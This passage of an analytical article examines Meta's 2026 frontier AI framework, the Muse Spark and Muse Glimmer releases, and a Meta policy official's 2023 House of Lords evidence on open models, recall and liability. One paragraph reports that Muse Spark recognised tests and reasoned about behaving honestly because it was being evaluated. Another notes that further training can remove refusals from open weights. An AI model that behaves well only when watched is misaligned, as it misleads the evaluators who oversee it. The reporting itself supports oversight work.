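| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to one, or deployment could uniquely enable one and no safeguard would work in the planned setting | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

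Meta's rules changed less than the new, much more permissive-sounding labels suggest. Its 2025 rules already allowed it to release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate. Meta has also lowered the threshold for a high rating, so a model now has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than be essential to one. Under the current rules, Meta would hold back a high or critical model if it could not show that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

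In cybersecurity, testers start with simple hacking puzzles and give the model ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. For biological weapons, Meta's example of a standard for safeguards requires the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get around its training. The 40% threshold is low, since a model could give unsafe answers more than half the time when testers use these tricks and still pass, although Meta may set a higher bar for riskier models.

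The test ought to be hardest to pass for models released with open weights. Before such a release, Meta has to consider attackers who can train the model further, and a fairly small amount of training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Meta also cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user once people have downloaded the weights. If Meta applies the rules strictly, some models that are safe enough for a chatbot on its own servers will fail the test for open release.

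Under the framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether to approve a frontier model. Privacy and policy staff can take part in the risk assessment but have no veto. Sherman therefore has no formal power over these approvals now, whatever influence he had over the early Llama releases.

### Muse, closed and then open

On 8 April 2026, a day after the date on its new framework, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and selected outsiders could connect their own software to it (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta judged the risks to be within safe margins. But Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta's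 own follow-up found early signs that this awareness affected a small number of alignment tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and Meta decided to go ahead with the release. This is awkward for a framework that relies on testing, because a model that behaves well only during tests could be rated safer than it is.

The next version was riskier. Meta's safety and security teams reported in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that the model reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. They concluded that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and Meta released the model in July.

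Zuckerberg promised new open models on the day Meta launched its first Muse model, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta released them on 10 August as Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. It trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, here Muse Spark. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

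Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the framework's thresholds (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). If version 1.2 was at least as capable as 1.1, Meta needed good evidence that its safeguards would survive further training by outsiders, since safety training is what they would try to undo. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Nothing links Sherman to any of these decisions.

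### Summits, a board seat and a change of policy chief

Sherman's recent work on AI seems to be mostly with people outside Meta. In the Stackforce profile, he says he represented Meta at the United Nations, at AI safety summits in the UK and elsewhere, and at the later summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026. Clegg was Meta's most prominent representative at the first UK summit, in 2023, so Sherman was at most part of a delegation there. Sherman also says he led Meta's $1 million investment in fellowships that place AI specialists in UK government departments.

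The profile also lists a seat since January 2026 on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. The organisation's own site neither confirms nor rules this out. Its *Our Team* page names Pineau as the director from Meta, but she left the company in 2025. It also still lists Ben Coppin, William Covington and Francesca Rossi, whose terms had ended when Partnership on AI announced three new directors. Sherman was not one of the three, and the organisation's 2026 announcement of a new chair and vice-chairs does not mention him either.

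Sherman's claim to the board seat is plausible, though so far his own word is the only evidence for it. Pineau's departure would have left Meta without a director, and IBM had already made a similar switch when Roslyn Docktor, a technology policy executive, joined as Rossi, an AI researcher, left.

Meta's policy leadership is changing too. Joel Kaplan, who replaced Clegg in early 2025, will leave in 2027, according to Allen (2026) in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, will take on external affairs, and C.J. Mahoney, the chief legal officer, will gain policy responsibilities. Allen also names Brian Rice, who heads US government affairs, and Tucker Bounds, the head of communications, as key figures in the transition. Sherman is not on that list, but it covers only the main figures, so his absence is weak evidence about his own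 position.

The undated ITIF biography gives Sherman's title as vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy. The latest evidence that he holds the post is the Stackforce profile, which lists it as his current job. Judging by the lengths of service it lists, the profile dates from around April 2026, about six months before the news about Kaplan.

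## What Sherman told Parliament about open models and regulation

Sherman gave the fullest known account of his views on open models to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November 2023, less than two weeks after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The committee was studying how large language models would develop over the next three years and what Britain should do about them. Sherman spoke for Meta, and Owen Larter, a director of public policy for responsible AI, spoke for Microsoft. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the exchange.

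The two companies had different commercial interests, since Meta gave away Llama's weights and Microsoft backed OpenAI, which kept its best models closed. Six days earlier, on 8 November, Baroness Harding had asked another panel whether the arguments on both sides were simply self-serving, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, answered that regulators should be somewhat sceptical of anyone from industry, and pointed out that she was from industry too.

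### The case for open release

The Bishop of Leeds asked Sherman whether open or closed models gave the better balance between innovation and risk. Sherman began by saying that very few companies can afford the data centre needed to build a large language model, so small firms and researchers depend on someone else releasing one. He had earlier described a person who runs an Instagram shop from a London flat and spends a lot of time answering customers, which a larger business would hire a team to do. A language model could take over some of that work. The shop could also rent a closed chatbot, but an open model gives the owner more control over cost and customer data.

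Sherman also argued that the technology improves faster when many people work on it. His example was the first Llama, which needed a lot of computing power until outside developers got it to run on a laptop. He credited this to Meta "open sourcing" the model and did not mention the leak, although at least some of the developers were probably working from leaked copies. The example still supports his point about outside developers, but it is weaker evidence for Meta's release policy.

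His security argument compared open models with ordinary software. Much of the code behind the internet is open source, he said, and people consider it secure for that reason. The comparison only partly holds. When someone finds a hole in open-source software, a programmer corrects the faulty lines and users install the update. A language model consists of billions of numbers, so there is no faulty line to correct. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, had told the peers on 8 November that he would learn nothing from looking at those numbers. Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI, which audits AI systems, gave a more worrying example. Academics had published a lot of evidence of racial and gender bias in open face recognition models, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them.

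Meta later conceded part of this. Its March 2024 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, acknowledged that a developer cannot issue patches for an open model as it can for traditional software. Meta argued that outsiders make up for this by finding problems that a closed developer would miss, and said that reports from Llama 2's users had led to changes in the next generation of models. Those changes do benefit users, but only those who switch to the newer version.

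Sherman's fourth argument was that open models are transparent because governments, researchers and other companies can study them for themselves. They can study the weights, but Meta did not publish Llama 2's training data. When a peer asked about that data later in the hearing, Sherman could not say whether it included copyrighted work.

Sherman presented open models as good for Meta too. Meta benefits from the improvements that outsiders make, and he said people would use its services more if they had better tools for creating things to share. Because Meta makes its money from advertising, it also loses less by giving a model away than a company that sells access to its models would.

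### The limits that Sherman accepted

Sherman told the bishop that Meta was "not dogmatic" about open source and had sometimes decided against it. His example was a speech-generation system that Meta's research lab had built and then withheld. He did not name the system or explain the risk, but Meta explained a similar decision in the 2024 comments. It had published a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, another voice model, but let only a small group of researchers use the model, because people might use such tools to impersonate someone's voice.

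Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, suggested that both companies had shifted towards a mixture of open and closed models. Sherman denied that Meta had, and recommended thinking of release as a continuum instead of a choice between two options. Solaiman had already published such a scale. At one end, only the developer's staff can use a model. Further along, the public can use it through a website, or programmers can connect their own software to it while the model stays on the developer's servers. Beyond that, people can download it, and at the far end the developer publishes everything, including the training data.

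The scale is useful, but releasing the weights is very different from the other steps because a developer can't undo it once people have downloaded them.

Larter's company, Microsoft, releases some models openly and owns GitHub, where programmers share open-source code, and he had no objection to open release in most cases. But he worried that the next generation of highly capable models might make it easier to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and said open release may not be appropriate for them. Sherman preferred to start with specific risks, work out how to test for each one, and then decide what to do, possibly limiting the release or not releasing the model at all. He also complained that nobody could agree on what a "frontier model" was.

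Both men therefore accepted that a company should sometimes withhold a model. For the most capable models, Larter leaned towards keeping the weights closed, while Sherman first wanted evidence of a specific danger. Larter's approach is safer if tests miss dangers, but it would keep more models closed needlessly if the dangers are exaggerated.

### Could Meta recall an unsafe model?

The bishop quoted Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's work on AI safety, as saying that a closed system gives a government something closer to an off switch. Sherman agreed that open source brought "additional challenges" and said developers needed to take care before release. Stowell later asked whether a company could recall a model found to be unsafe, as manufacturers do with other products.

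Meta cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The weights are files, and anyone who has them can run the model without connecting to Meta. Meta could take the files off its own site, ask other sites to do the same, publish a safer version and sue people who broke the licence, but none of this would delete the copies people already have or stop them from passing those copies on.

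Sherman said that it depended on the technology and how people were using it. He then made three points:

- Developers should think about safety before release, which he called the main safeguard.
- Deployers have work to do as well, such as the further training and filtering that Meta's Responsible Use Guide advised.
- Licences and acceptable use policies set rules for how people use a model, and companies and governments can take steps to enforce them.

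PC Gamer called this a "somewhat rambling response" and complained that Sherman had turned a direct question into a wider point about responsible use by other people. The criticism is fair, because none of the three points describes a recall. The site was too hard on Larter when it noted that he did not respond at all, although it acknowledged that time was short. According to the transcript, Stowell asked to move on unless Larter had something really exciting to add, and Larter agreed.

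Meta was much clearer in writing four months later. It said it knew of no technical way to regain control of released weights that determined and well-resourced people could not overcome, and that it therefore focused on assessing models before release. Sherman could have strengthened his first point by telling the peers the same thing.

A recent release from the Chinese AI company Moonshot shows how much checks before release can achieve. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*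 (2026).

Moonshot acted on a specific risk before release, as Sherman recommended, but its model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. His other two safeguards would do little here, because a criminal who downloads the model is also its deployer and is unlikely to add filters or obey the licence. If 81% turns out to be too dangerous, Moonshot cannot take the model back.

### Audits instead of licences

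Larter wanted the government to license the most capable models. A developer would have to show that it had tested a model thoroughly, dealt with the risks it found and protected the weights from theft. The operators of the largest AI data centres would need licences too. Existing regulators would oversee products built on the models, such as a system that helps decide who gets a loan.

Sherman agreed with much of this, and said that British regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, were already active on AI. But he objected to licences, saying that only large companies would have the resources to get approval in advance, which would limit competition. He preferred a system in which companies assess their own models before release and take on further duties if a model crosses a risk threshold. They would have to document all this, but would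 not need the government's permission.

Harding asked whether this could work like company accounts, which have to meet clear standards but are not signed off by the government. "Yes, that is exactly right," Sherman said. Companies would show that they had met agreed standards, and a regulator could "come behind" and assess their work.

The comparison makes his proposal sound stricter than it was. An outside auditor checks a large company's accounts, but Sherman described only the company's own documents, which a regulator might inspect. Even Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC required an independent assessor.

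Timing matters more, because a company can correct and reissue its accounts when a regulator finds a mistake, but it cannot take back open weights. Inspectors who come only after release can punish a bad decision but not reverse it. Sherman's system would work reasonably well for closed models, and for open ones if an outsider checked the assessment before the company published the weights. That check would come close to the licence he opposed, though it could be limited to the few most capable models so that small developers were exempt.

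Sherman's argument about competition was sound. It also suited Meta, which could easily have afforded a licence but might have struggled to get one for an open model. In its 2024 comments, Meta urged the US government to build agreement on standards instead of passing binding rules at that point, and said it was too early to require particular tests. Sherman had told the peers that companies would be required to meet agreed standards. The two positions are compatible, because experts had not yet agreed on the standards, but the approach in the written comments would have delayed any obligation for longer.

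### Who is responsible for a shop's chatbot

Harding also asked who should be liable when something goes wrong, since one company may build a model, another may turn it into a product and a third may use it. Sherman said that responsibility lay "at every level of the chain". He said the builder should take care over the training data and be open about what the model can and cannot do. The company that puts the model into a product should make sure it suits the purpose, and users are responsible for their own judgement.

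Suppose that the Instagram shop sells earrings and its owner sets up a customer service bot built on Llama. A customer with a nickel allergy asks whether a pair is safe, the bot wrongly says that it contains no nickel, and the customer gets a rash. This case is invented, but Sherman's scheme would divide it roughly as follows:

| Who | What they should have done | When they would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
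| Meta | Chosen the training data with care and warned that Llama can make up facts | If it had hidden a known weakness or overstated the model's reliability |
| The shop, or the firm that built its bot | Given the bot an accurate list of materials, tested it and sent allergy questions to a person | If it had let the bot guess |
| The customer | Used the bot sensibly | Not here, but perhaps after tricking it into promising a free pair |

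Most of the blame falls on the shop or its supplier, which makes sense because Meta cannot know what the earrings contain or even that the shop exists. But a one-person business is the least able to test a language model, and it is the kind of user Sherman had said would benefit most. Larger companies were worried too, and Zoë Webster, director of data and AI at the telecoms company BT, told the same inquiry that BT might be held responsible for a model without knowing its training data or how it had been tested. Sherman did not say how a court should divide the damages if Meta's warning was vague and the shop's testing was poor.

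### The copyright questions

Lord Foster of Bath argued that British law required a licence to copy and analyse protected work for a commercial product, and asked how Meta complied. Sherman said he was not a copyright expert. He said Meta built its models on public, broadly available data, and that the courts would take "a decade or more" to settle how the law applied. Foster asked whether Sherman was confident that Meta had used no copyrighted material. Sherman said he was not the right person to ask about specific data.

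Foster then asked whether Meta should pay in principle. Sherman wanted copyright owners to control how others use their work, but he was wary of making AI companies negotiate with each owner separately or pay for content that had no economic value to them. Minutes later, however, he told Lord Kamall that language models need huge amounts of data to work well, so companies evidently get some value from the material as a whole.

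As a practical answer, Sherman suggested robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs whether they may copy its pages. It is already widespread and takes little effort to set up, but the site's owner controls it rather than the author, so it would not protect a novelist whose book had turned up on a pirate site such as LibGen.

Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, an author himself, said he had to deal with requests for payment when he quoted other people's work. He accepted that the models needed a wide range of text, but thought common decency mattered too. Larter also avoided saying whether creators should be paid, and pointed to the exceptions for data mining in the EU and Japan. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright* concluded that Sherman and Larter both appeared to want Britain to change its law in the same direction.

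### "Pretty far away"

Sherman urged the peers to be concrete about risks. He said "sci-fi-style superintelligence" was by most accounts "pretty far away", though people obviously needed to think about it, and contrasted it with nearer problems such as misinformation.

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, within about four years of the hearing. Other forecasts are later. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happened this century.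 The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before many of the year's biggest advances in mathematics.

These forecasts measure different things, so they can't settle whether Sherman was right. His view was common in 2023 and is still defensible if the longer forecasts are right, but it now looks much too relaxed as a basis for policy. Meta itself added loss of control to its safety framework in 2026.

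### The committee's report and what came later

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. It agreed with Sherman that rules should not shut out smaller companies. It asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, without favouring open models over closed ones, and to avoid stifling developers of low-risk open models. It also wanted accredited standards and audits, including audits by independent firms, which Sherman had not proposed.

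The peers went further than Sherman had on safety. They found that the uncontrollable spread of highly capable open models posed a credible security risk, and noted that nobody could undo a release. They thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, and instead asked the government's AI Safety Institute to find ways to track released models and to review when it was safe to publish weights, code and training data.

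The committee also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and powers to suspend a release, order a recall or make websites take a model down. A suspension could work for an open model if it came before people downloaded the files. A takedown order would make the files harder to find, but would not remove copies that people already had.

The peers quoted Sherman's view that responsibility lay at every level of the chain, but found it unclear how far a developer's liability went. They wanted the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, to look into it. They rejected his patience over copyright, citing his estimate of a decade or more and writing that the government could not "sit on its hands for the next decade" and should change the law if necessary. They were no more worried than he was about superintelligence, and thought it highly likely that no threat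 to human existence would emerge within ten years.

That November, Stowell continued to defend open models in a Lords debate on the report, urging the government to avoid policies that would limit open-source AI or exclude smaller companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

Meta repeated the phrase "not dogmatic" in its 2024 comments. It also wrote that open release might not make business sense for some models, given estimates that training the next generation would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. Sherman had not given the peers this reason for withholding models.

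Sherman continued to speak for open models. *Doing it Right*, North Capital Forum's announcement of a 2025 conference session with him, advertised examples of Llama in use in Mexico and a discussion of how open tools help countries keep control of their technology and data. It emphasised national independence more than he had in London, although the wording may be the organisers' own. His evidence to Parliament's human rights committee in February 2026 on assessing risks before release was much the same as in 2023.
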